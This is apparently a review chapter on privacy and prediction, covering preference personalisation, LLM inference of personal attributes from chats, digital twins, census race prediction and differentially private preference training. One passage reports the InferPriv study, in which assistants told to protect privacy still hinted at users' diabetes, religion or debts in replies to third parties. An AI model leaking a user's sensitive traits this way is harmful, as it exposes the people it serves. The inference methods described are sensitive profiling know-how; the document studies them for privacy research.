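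PAFO trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to imitate the right specialist for each user. It requires group labels for the raters but not for a new user. A specialist for the PersonalLLM minority reached 86.7% for that group but only 74.5% for the majority, so the combined model has a smaller gain for the minority in order to serve everyone.

This makes each minority rater's decision to share data unusually important to people like her. Among 1,000 DSP users, 50 would belong to each minority type and 600 to the largest type. One user's withdrawal would remove 2% of a minority type's data, compared with 0.17% of the largest type's. Fifty people might also find it easier than 600 to agree to withhold their data. Doing so would make them harder to predict, but they would probably get worse answers because the system would tend to treat them like everyone else.

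### Filling gaps from similar users

A system may know some of a person's tastes well and others hardly at all. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills such gaps with information from similar users. Its system writes product reviews as a particular Amazon customer would, rather than scoring answers for her.

It uses a language model to identify traits that vary between reviewers, such as critical tone and preferred genre. It then summarises each person's reviews on every trait and labels how strong the evidence is. If a person's reviews show her favourite genre but little about her tone, the system finds people who resemble her in other ways and uses their tone. It relies less on these people when her own reviews provide stronger evidence. The prompt for her review can also include short quotations from these people's reviews.

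Zhang and colleagues used ROUGE-1, which measures the word overlap between a generated review and the one the customer wrote. For books, the score was 0.291 without personalisation, 0.362 with the best earlier method and 0.395 with CoPersona. For films and television, CoPersona improved on the best earlier method only slightly, from 0.306 to 0.314. For musical instruments, it did no better than a simpler system that looked up the customer's own past reviews.

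Removing the text borrowed from similar customers lowered the score for books by 0.013. Using the customer's most recent reviews, instead of those most relevant to the product, raised it by 0.011, so better use of her own data helped almost as much as the borrowed text. Removing the component that numerically blends her traits with other people's made a bigger difference, 0.028, but that component also uses her own data.

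### A language model in place of past users

All these methods need choices from earlier users, real or simulated, which a new service may not have. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) instead uses a language model to guess a user's preferences. For example, the model estimates how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. The system converts these estimates into starting weights for a formula that extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, then updates the weights as the traveller makes real choices.

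The researchers tested this on seven data sets of choices about transport, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 test users in each. With no choices from the user, the method was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformed starting point. This comparison somewhat favors the method, because the uninformed starting point did worse than guessing on two of the data sets.

In the London travel data, where guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, the method was right 62% of the time. A model fitted to the choices of about 1,200 other travellers was right 78% of the time. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, the language model's estimates did as well as a survey of about 6 to 40 people, depending on the data set. On simple accuracy, they did only as well as a survey of about six people at most, except in the beer data.

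Most of the benefit came from the language model's knowledge of the task, not of the person. Details such as a traveller's age and reason for travelling raised accuracy from 47% to 62% in London, but personal details added little on most of the data sets. For American car buyers, accuracy fell from 57% to 52% when they were included. As the user made choices, the uninformed starting point also soon became as accurate as the language model's, and on three of the data sets this took only one choice.

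The method does not need records of past users' choices, but the language model's estimate of what people will pay to save an hour still comes from text that other people wrote. A traveller could not have prevented that estimate by keeping her own trips private, even if she had persuaded every other traveller to do the same.

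## Language models that predict a person from chats and surveys

Language models can also infer facts about a person from what she types, such as where she lives or how much she earns, and they are often right when the text contains good clues. A model can also serve as a digital twin of a real person, where it is given her past answers and is asked to answer new questions as she would. Digital twins are worse at telling one person from another than their accuracy scores suggest.

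### How ordinary text gives a person away

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre.

The commuter never mentioned a city. The model learned to link hook turns with Melbourne from its training text, which other people wrote. Suppose 1% of a forum's users live in Melbourne and they mention hook turns 400 times as often as everyone else. By Bayes' rule, a single mention raises the odds that a user lives there from 1:99 to 400:99, a probability of about 80%. A long chat history contains many such clues, and some can hint at income or health. A question about holiday plans may suggest a budget, and a request for help with a sick-leave email gives some information about the writer's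 health and job.

Kosinski and colleagues needed both Likes and survey answers from the same volunteers to learn which Likes went with which traits. A language model can infer traits without this paired data because its training text already contains the associations. Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 could profile people at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers.

Inference is different from memorisation, in which a model repeats personal details from its training data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection for chats. Neither line of work would help the commuter. A model can make inferences about someone who isn't in its training data.

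### How accurate the inferences are

Staab and colleagues read the comments of 520 Reddit users and recorded eight attributes wherever they could work them out. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%.

The researchers could label only some attributes for each user, even though they had picked forums where people were likely to reveal them, so the 85% figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 could profile 85% of people. The table shows how many of the 520 users GPT-4 demonstrably got right.

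| Attribute | Users with a label | Accuracy on those users | Correct guesses as a share of all 520 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 52% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | 38% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% | 18% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 5% |

GPT-4 may also have been right about some of the unlabelled users, but the researchers had no answers to check against. People labelled the other users by reading their comments, so the study measures how well GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who could have been wrong about a user.

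Accuracy was similar in more recent tests, which often used artificial text. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) correctly inferred 86.7% of attributes in SynthPAI, a collection of invented online comments, and 84.6% in a second data set. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) used 240 invented conversations. The model's first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it inferred, and one of its three guesses was right for 94.3%. But it inferred only 43% of the attributes on the list, so its first guesses were right for about a third of the whole list.

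Real chats are a harder test. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used ChatGPT histories that people had donated and the researchers had stripped of identifying details. From these, an open model, Llama 3.3, predicted country with an F1 score of 0.86, gender with 0.76 and age bracket with 0.51. F1 is 1 for perfect predictions and falls when the model puts people in the wrong category or misses people who belong in one. The same people's search and watch histories were about as revealing.

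### Could the writer have prevented it?

Removing obvious personal details only partly prevents these predictions. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to delete places, names, dates and numbers from the comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Among the labels that human readers found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, because the clues were in phrases that the tool didn't detect as personal.

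People also find it hard to spot these clues. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed short texts to 240 Americans and asked which attributes a language model could infer. The participants did only slightly better than chance. After learning the answer, they tried to rewrite each text to block the inference, and succeeded 28% of the time. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy but the least effective, probably because a paraphrase usually keeps the clue. Using vaguer wording or asking ChatGPT to rewrite the text worked better.

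Khan and colleagues designed their system to trace each inference back to the posts behind it, so that a user could edit only those few posts. This would help with text she still controls, but it wouldn't change what the model has learned about hook turns from everyone else.

### What an assistant reveals to other people

An assistant that stores sensitive information about its user can reveal that information without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the records of invented users. Some of the records pointed to a sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or financial trouble. The models then replied on the user's behalf to routine messages about things like hotel bookings and company dinners.

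In one example, the assistant asks a travel coordinator for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never mentions diabetes, but the coordinator can guess the condition because she knows what people with diabetes tend to need. In the experiment, another language model played the recipient and made three guesses from each reply. Huang and colleagues subtracted the cases where it would have guessed correctly even without the sensitive records.

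When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but the recipient could still infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively. These rates count a leak if any of five replies gave the attribute away, so a single reply would leak less often. But none of the tasks required the assistant to act on the sensitive records, so it could have left the hints out, or asked whether the room had a fridge without mentioning medicine.

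### What users thought of inferences about themselves

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that drew inferences from people's ChatGPT histories and showed them the results. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences. Each participant chose about half of the inferences they judged, and the tool added others that it rated especially sensitive.

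Participants considered 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. However, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. Average comfort was 3.2 for intrusive inferences they had expected and 1.7 for those they had not. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't realised that her chats could lead to it.

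Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they considered wrong and 15 that they considered accurate. The accurate ones included an inference about legal records and gender identity, and others that exposed unpublished research. Some of the wrong ones arose because the tool treated other people's words in a user's chat history as evidence about the user. One participant had pasted a job advertisement into a chat, and the tool took a detail in it as a fact about the participant. In other cases it used messages from someone who shared the account.

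Participants were much more comfortable with the chat provider using the inferences than with advertisers or outside tools using them. Average comfort was 3.75 for the provider improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers choosing advertisements and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. For all three uses, participants were less comfortable with inferences about relationships than with inferences about interests. Several participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the provider but not with advertisers. Some feared that advertisers would exploit health problems or other weaknesses.

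Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the scores can't show whether people would also object if the provider used the inferences for its own advertising. The study also had few participants, mostly young and familiar with AI.

### Advertising, memory and training

Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced personalised advertisements based on the context of conversations. Providers also personalise answers using memory, facts that the system saves from earlier chats and adds to later prompts. Users can generally read and delete these facts.

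A system may save the fact that a user asked for help with a sick-leave email, and infer from it that she has a health problem. Switching off memory keeps saved facts out of later prompts, but the model can still make inferences from the current conversation, and advertisements can still be based on it. The provider's own rules determine whether switching off memory also stops it from using earlier chats to choose advertisements. Neither Monteiro and colleagues nor Mireshghallah and Li settle that question.

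Memory, training and storage can each have different rules. Mireshghallah and Li found that by autumn 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were all training on consumers' chats unless the consumer opted out, with some exceptions for paying customers. OpenAI had separated its chat history setting from its training setting in 2024. If a user who had opted out gave an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI could still train on the whole conversation. It also kept "temporary" chats for up to 30 days.

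Opting out of training keeps a user's own chats out of future models, but those models can still learn the patterns from everyone else's data, as with Alice and the loyalty programme.

### Digital twins

Digital twins are language models meant to predict how a particular person would answer a question that nobody has asked her. This is harder than inferring that she lives in Melbourne, but companies already sell digital twins as a replacement for surveys.

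*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models predict individual people in 19 new experiments with 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or accept hiring by algorithm. The participants had earlier answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. The researchers gave each person's earlier answers to GPT-4.1 and had it respond to the new questions in that person's place.

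Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one sixth of the scale, so its accuracy is 0.833. A second measure, correlation, shows whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins that did too.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
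| Her demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about her | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy figures look high because even a poor guess is usually fairly close to the real answer. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, random guesses would score 0.67, and choosing the middle every time would score 0.75. The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 compared with demographics alone, which could easily be due to chance.

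The correlations show that the 500 answers helped the model tell people apart, but not by much. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In the latest version of the study, from 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted those answers. The table shows how often different predictions exactly matched a person's answer.

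| Prediction | Exact matches |
| --- | --- |
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Claude with her demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude with her interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with her interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with the same information, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| Her own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

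People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. On this measure, Claude scores 92% with the interview and survey (72.8 divided by 79.5), but giving everybody the most common answer scores 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between this baseline and the person's own consistency a twin closes. Claude closes about two thirds of the gap with the interview and survey, but only 5% with demographics.

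Tests of the smaller model compare the value of a person's own data with that of other people's. The model was right 69.0% of the time when it had the person's interview and survey but no training on other participants, and 62.2% of the time when it had that training but only the person's demographics. With both the training and the person's interview and survey, it was right 75.2% of the time. Other people's answers therefore added about 6 percentage points, and the person's own interview and survey added 13.

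A person may not have to say very much for a language model to predict them. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, Claude's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Park and colleagues count only exact matches, while Peng and colleagues give credit for near misses, which raises the score of any cautious guess. Suppose two people's answers are 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by 1 each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by 1 each time, so it has the same accuracy, even though it correctly identifies who gave the higher answer. Only the correlation between predicted and actual answers is higher for the second model.

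Correlations can also mislead. Peng and colleagues point out that the original version of Park's study calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose the average answers to three questions are 6, 4 and 2. Gina answers 7, 4 and 1, and Hal answers 5, 4 and 3. A model that predicts the averages for both has a perfect correlation with each, because it correctly predicts which questions get high answers, even though it misses that Gina and Hal disagree on two of the three questions. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, so a model would get no credit for predicting the average for everyone.

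*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with other people's average answer in four public data sets. The average was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the data from Peng's experiments, it scored 76.9 and the language-model twins scored 75.8. A company that knew nothing about a participant but asked a sample of other people would, on average, have predicted her answers slightly better than her twin did.

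The studies also asked different kinds of questions. Interviews about people's lives and politics naturally contain clues to their answers on a survey of social attitudes, although Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. Peng's experiments asked about many subjects that the earlier 500 questions hadn't covered. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports a correlation of up to 0.590 for twins of 500 people in a long-running German household survey, about three times as high as in Peng's experiments. The twins were tested on 183 questions held back from the same survey, so the model probably had answers on closely related subjects.

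### What is easy to predict and what is hard

Ahn and colleagues split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's difference from that average. In a data set where people had answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation in these differences was stable, and the rest was noise that no model could predict. Most of the stable variation was specific to the question rather than due to a general tendency to give high or low answers. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do and coriander less.

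The language model recovered only about a tenth of these question-specific tastes. Each person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, so the tastes were real and predictable. The model did far better on questions about government policies than on other subjects, though people's tastes were about equally stable in both. Political views tend to correlate with one another, and often with demographics.

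Given the same records, a simple statistical model did better than the language model because it also learned from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. It explained 15% of the variation in people's differences from the average, compared with 5% for the language model. As with reward features, other people's answers showed which of a person's earlier answers were relevant.

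Choices are often harder to predict than opinions. Park's participants played games in which they decided how much real money to share or risk. The model predicted these choices no better from an interview than from demographics, and no better than if it had predicted the average choice for everybody. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) offers a possible reason. In this study, 46 adults gave an hour-long interview and then answered 25 questions about dilemmas. The interviews revealed traits relevant to the dilemmas, but not how people would weigh them when deciding. Follow-up questions tailored to each person improved predictions of personality but not of decisions.

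People with unusual traits are also hard to predict. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each writer would. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and the models often gave middling scores to people whose real scores were very high or very low.

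Twins can still be useful when nobody needs to know about a particular person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while giving little information about which participants differed from the average.

### When a stereotype looks like knowledge

A model can score well by giving each person the typical answer for her group. Suppose that 70 out of 100 women of a certain age and background prefer quiet holidays and the other 30 prefer loud ones. One model predicts "quiet" for all of them. A second model uses what each woman has said about herself to predict "loud" for 30 of them, and is right about 15 of those 30. Both models are right about 70 women in total.

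| | Same answer for everyone | Personal predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Women who like loud holidays correctly identified | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Average correct after shuffling predictions among the women | 70 | 58 |

Both models are right 70% of the time, but only one has learned anything about individuals. Shuffling the predictions so that each woman gets somebody else's shows which one. If a model's accuracy stays the same after the shuffle, its predictions contained nothing specific to individual women.

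The twins in Peng's experiments relied heavily on stereotypes, even though they were given 500 of each person's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of a model given only the person's demographics, and by 0.252 from the person's real answers. Some of the larger gap is due to noise in how people answer.

Richer information about a person can help a model predict them. Park and colleagues found that a model given only a person's demographics agreed with that person 61% of the time and with a model given no information about anyone 75% of the time. With an interview and survey, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64% of the time.

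Attribute inference has the same weakness. Llama's explanations of its guesses about the donated ChatGPT histories repeatedly relied on stereotyped associations, and it made more errors for some demographic groups than for others. Such guesses are often right for people who fit the stereotype. For someone who doesn't, a confident explanation based on her own messages can hide the fact that the guess relies on a stereotype about her group.

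A model can still apply the stereotype to someone who refuses to answer surveys, because it needs only other people's data and a few basic facts about her. Refusing would do more to protect her particular tastes. For now, a model that lacks her answers about holidays, or about anything closely related, will usually have to guess her holiday preferences from those of similar people.

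## Census predictions and the limits of differential privacy

A surname and an address are often enough to guess an American's race, because the US Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of very small areas. In 2021, this kind of prediction set off a dispute about what privacy rules should protect. The Bureau was about to add random noise to its 2020 statistics to meet a standard called differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change what an organisation publishes. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, found that they could predict the race of about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina as well with the noisy data as with the older data. The same reasoning applies to any preference that varies between groups.

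### Predicting race from a name and an address

The method they used, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, treats the address and the surname as two clues. It starts with the share of each racial or ethnic group in the voter's census block, and then adjusts for how common her surname is in each group:

P(race | surname, block) ∝ P(race | block) × P(surname | race)

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The formula assumes that within each group, surnames don't vary from block to block.

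Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a block are Hispanic, and a voter's surname is 50 times as common among Hispanic people as among others. The odds that she is Hispanic rise from 20:80 to 1,000:80, a probability of 92.6%. If only two of the 100 people were Hispanic, the same surname would give a probability of about 51%.

Kenny and colleagues checked their predictions against the race voters gave when they registered. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman reports in a blog post about the study that the error rate averaged about 10% when the method also used first and middle names.

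The researchers compared the published 2010 census data with three versions to which the Bureau had added different amounts of noise. The version with the most noise made the predictions slightly less accurate. The middle version made them slightly more accurate, perhaps by chance, and the version with the least noise made little difference.

Noise makes little difference in this example. If it changed the block's count of Hispanic residents from 20 to 23, the probability that the voter is Hispanic would rise only from 92.6% to 93.7%. Her own census record matters even less. Without it, the Bureau would count 19 Hispanic people out of 99, and the probability would be 92.2%.

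### The smoker

The first version of the working paper concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Ten privacy researchers, including Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied within days in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). They compared the voters to Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk. Researchers discovered this link before he was born, so the discovery can't have violated his privacy. The reply argued that if it did count as a violation, science itself would be a privacy attack.

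In their view, a voter's name and address are like Mr S's smoking, and her predicted race is like his cancer risk. The prediction describes how names, places and race are correlated in the population. It could change if she moved across the country or changed her name, though her race would stay the same.

The Bureau had adopted the new system because of a different threat. It had protected people by swapping some households' details with those of similar households nearby, but it found that it could still reconstruct individual records by combining the published 2010 tables. According to Hullman, an attacker who matched these records to outside data could correctly recover race and other details for 17% of the population, or for 58% if the attacker's names and addresses were as good as the Bureau's own. Such an attack recovers what the census recorded about a person, so it can reveal her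 race even when her name or neighbourhood suggests a different one.

Kenny and colleagues revised parts of their paper after reading the reply. In their *Comment* (2023), they agreed that accurate predictions don't violate differential privacy but pointed out that it is only one definition of privacy. Another is absolute disclosure risk, which measures how likely an observer is to learn something about a person from the published data and everything else the observer knows. By that definition, an accurate prediction is as bad as a reconstructed record. They added that the Bureau's main reason for the new system was to stop people from working out individuals' race.

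Hullman supports differential privacy and accepts the distinction between the two kinds of attack. But she thought it would be hard to persuade the public both that recovering race for 17% to 58% of people is alarming and that predicting it for even more people doesn't measure how well the system protects them.

The two sides measure different things. For the voter in the example, differential privacy concerns the 0.4 percentage points her own record adds, and absolute disclosure risk concerns the 92.6%. If she doesn't want strangers to know her race, the 92.6% matters more to her, but she can do almost nothing about it. This doesn't settle whether such an inference can wrong her.

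The comparison with Mr S is also less convincing for very small areas. In a block of four people, one person's record changes a group's share by 25 percentage points, so the table reveals a good deal about that person in particular. Adding random noise of a few people to the counts hides that person's contribution, but barely affects the figures for a block of 400.

In June 2026, the Trump administration banned the Census Bureau from using noise to protect privacy, as Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. Bureau officials have since conceded that the ban will prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families warned in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*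 (2026) that data on race and ethnicity could be lost.

Withholding data could weaken predictions more than noise did. If the Bureau stopped publishing race for individual blocks, an observer would have to start from the racial makeup of a larger area. In a county that was 10% Hispanic, the estimated probability that the voter is Hispanic would be 85% instead of 92.6%. But people who use these data for other purposes, such as drawing fair electoral districts, would lose them too.

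### What differential privacy bounds

A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results O:

P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0, the record has no effect on the results. If ε is 0.5, no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with one version of the record as with the other. Many practical systems use a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a tiny probability, δ, of exceeding this limit.

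Suppose a travel firm surveys 10,000 women about whether they prefer quiet holidays. Each woman's phone sends her true answer with probability 62.25% and the opposite answer otherwise. A report of "quiet" is then 1.65 times as likely from someone who prefers quiet holidays as from someone who doesn't, so ε is 0.5.

If 90% of the women prefer quiet holidays, about 59.8% of the reports will say "quiet". The firm knows how often the phones reverse an answer, so it can work out the true share:

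(0.598 − 0.3775) / (0.6225 − 0.3775) = 0.90

With 10,000 women, the typical error in this estimate is only two percentage points, so the firm has learned the group's taste quite accurately even though it can't rely on any single report.

Iris is one of the women who took part. Before looking at her report, the firm should put the chance that she prefers quiet holidays at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If her report is "quiet", the odds rise to 14.8 to 1, or about 94%. If it is "loud", they fall to 5.5 to 1, or about 85%.

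The table applies the same calculation to other values of ε. It shows the furthest that Iris's own protected record could move an observer's estimate from 90%.

| ε | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 94% |
| 1 | 77% | 96% |
| 3 | 31% | 99.4% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 99.996% |

Even perfect protection leaves the estimate at 90%. The firm could apply the same estimate to a similar woman who refused to take part. Differential privacy is meant to work this way. Bun and colleagues see it as a strength that researchers can still learn about a population while protecting the people in the data.

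### When records are correlated

The limits of 85% and 94% rest on the assumption that the observer has already accounted for what everyone else's records reveal about Iris. Kifer and Machanavajjhala challenged this kind of assumption in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), arguing that no method can provide both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data was generated, including how people's records depend on one another.

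For example, suppose Iris lives in a household of ten, and an illness is so infectious that either all ten have it or none do. A health agency publishes the number of ill people in the household, with random noise that shifts the figure by two on average. This standard method achieves an ε of 0.5 because changing one person's record changes the count by at most one. But the true count must be 0 or 10. An observer who guesses that Iris is ill if the published figure is above five, and well otherwise, will be right 96% of the time, even if he started with no idea whether she was ill.

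One reply is that the guarantee concerns the effect of Iris's record, not everything an observer can learn about her. Tschantz, Sen and Datta argued in 2020 that differential privacy limits this effect no matter how strongly the records are correlated. If the agency left Iris out of the count, the observer could still use the other nine people's records to make a prediction about her and would be right about 95% of the time. Including her record raises that accuracy by about one percentage point.

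This reply is less convincing when a person's participation changes other people's records. In Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example, someone joins a social network and his friends then become friends with each other. Deleting his record would not delete those friendships, so it would not undo the effect of his joining.

Another reply is to protect related people as a group. To give the household of ten a combined ε of 0.5, the agency could use an ε of 0.05 for each person, which requires ten times as much noise. The observer would then be right only 61% of the time. The extra noise would hardly matter in a count covering a million people. But this approach can't hide a taste that a whole population shares, because the group would have to include everyone, and the firm could then learn almost nothing from its survey.

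Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed Pufferfish, a framework in which the designer specifies which facts to protect and how the data might be correlated. This can cover cases like the household, but the designer has to know which correlations matter. A similar requirement applies to the mediator proposed by Acemoglu and colleagues, which removes what sellers' records reveal about people who refuse to sell.

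### Hiding a rater's choice during training

AI developers can use the same idea to protect the people whose choices train their language models. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) define preference privacy, which protects only a rater's choice between two answers. It limits how much an observer who already knows the question and both answers can learn about which answer the rater preferred.

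PrivDPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. For each choice, DPO pushes the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other. The push is stronger when the model favours the rejected answer. Reversing the rater's choice would change only the direction and strength of this push. A single number gives both, so PrivDPO needs to disguise only that number.

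Suppose a rater is choosing between answers A and B. Ordinary DPO would push the model towards A with a strength of 0.4 if she chose A, or towards B with a strength of 0.6 if she chose B. With an ε of 0.5, PrivDPO instead makes one of two much larger pushes at random:

| Rater's choice | Chance of a 1.94 push towards A | Chance of a 2.14 push towards B | Average push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62% | 38% | 0.4 towards A |
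| B | 38% | 62% | 0.6 towards B |

Either choice could produce either push, so an observer who sees one push learns little about what she chose. But the average push is the same as in ordinary DPO, so over thousands of choices the randomness largely cancels out and the model learns what raters tend to like.

The loss in quality was fairly small. Jiang and colleagues trained three small models on three data sets with an ε of 0.5, and had GPT-4.1 compare the answers. PrivDPO's answers beat ordinary DPO's in 40% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model and data set, and beat answers from models with no preference training in 61% to 86%.

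### What a model could guess without the labels

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could use the trained model to work out which answers raters had chosen. Some choices are predictable from the text alone, so a good guess isn't necessarily a leak. To account for this, they compared the trained model with one that had never seen the raters' choices, and compared pairs of answers used in training with new pairs.

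The table uses invented numbers to show how the test works.

| Correct guesses | Pairs used in training | New pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model that never saw the choices | 55% | 55% |
| Trained model | 75% | 65% |
| Gain | 20 points | 10 points |

The model's gain on new pairs comes from learning what people generally like. The additional ten points on the training pairs suggest that it has memorised particular choices. In the real test, this memorisation advantage was 7.4 to 9.8 points for ordinary DPO and less than one point for PrivDPO with an ε of 0.5.

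However, this score doesn't measure how many choices were predictable anyway. In the example, the score would still be ten points if the model that never saw the choices were right 60% of the time on both sets of pairs, because that accuracy cancels out. Jiang and colleagues report only the score, not that model's accuracy. Their results therefore show that PrivDPO revealed little extra about the raters' choices, but not how well an attacker could have guessed them without it.

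Their figures for new pairs better indicate what a model can predict about choices it has never seen. On Anthropic-HH, a collection of choices between answers in conversations with AI, guessing would identify the preferred answer half the time. One model did so in 64.8% of new pairs when trained with ordinary DPO. When trained with PrivDPO, it did so in 63.6% with an ε of 1 and 59.4% with an ε of 0.5.

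With an ε of 1, the model could therefore predict new choices almost as well as if the raters had no protection. This helps the developer, who wants the model to learn what people like, but it also means that someone who never rated anything is almost as predictable as they would be without that protection. The figures cover raters in general, so they don't show how well the model would predict one person's unusual tastes.

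The model may also have learned some preferences before the protected training began. Jiang and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't cover information already in the starting model, which may have included some of the same public data.

### Protecting the question as well as the choice

Protecting only a user's preferences is not enough when the question itself is sensitive. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer who asks about changing his Parkinson's medication. Hiding which answer he preferred would not hide his illness, so the paper's method protects the question, both answers and the choice together.

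This is harder, because the protected information can affect every part of the model. When Jiang and colleagues tried a standard method that adds noise to all the model's parameters during training, the model's accuracy on new pairs was only 55%, compared with 64% without privacy, even with an ε of 16, which is a very weak guarantee.

Cho and Sun reduce the damage by adding noise only when they train a reward model. The unchanged language model then writes several answers, and the reward model picks the best. Picking an answer uses no further private data, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Their method did better than earlier private methods at every level of privacy they tested. They also prove that privacy adds its own error to the usual error from limited data.

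### Protecting all of one person's choices

PrivDPO's guarantee covers one choice at a time, but a rater may make dozens, and together they can reveal a taste that no single choice would. If Iris made ten choices that all depended on whether she likes brief answers, each with an ε of 0.5, their combined ε would be 5. An observer who was 90% sure that she likes brief answers could end up anywhere from 6% to 99.9% sure.

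Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, protect all of a person's choices together. The simplest method, reversing some of her choices at random as the travel firm's phones did, would record them barely more accurately than a coin toss if each person made 50 choices and the total ε were 3. Each choice would get an ε of only 0.06, so the system would keep her real choice 51.5% of the time.

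Their method instead averages the changes each person's choices would make to the reward model, then adds noise to the average across people. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using 50 choices from each of 1,800 users. With an ε of 8, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of a model with no preference training 63% of the time. With an ε of 3, this fell to 39%, so preference training made the summaries worse in GPT-4's judgment.

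An ε of 8 is a weak guarantee. As the earlier table shows, it would allow an observer who is 90% sure of something to become nearly certain that it is true or that it is false. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker would probably learn much less, but the guarantee doesn't rule out the worst case.

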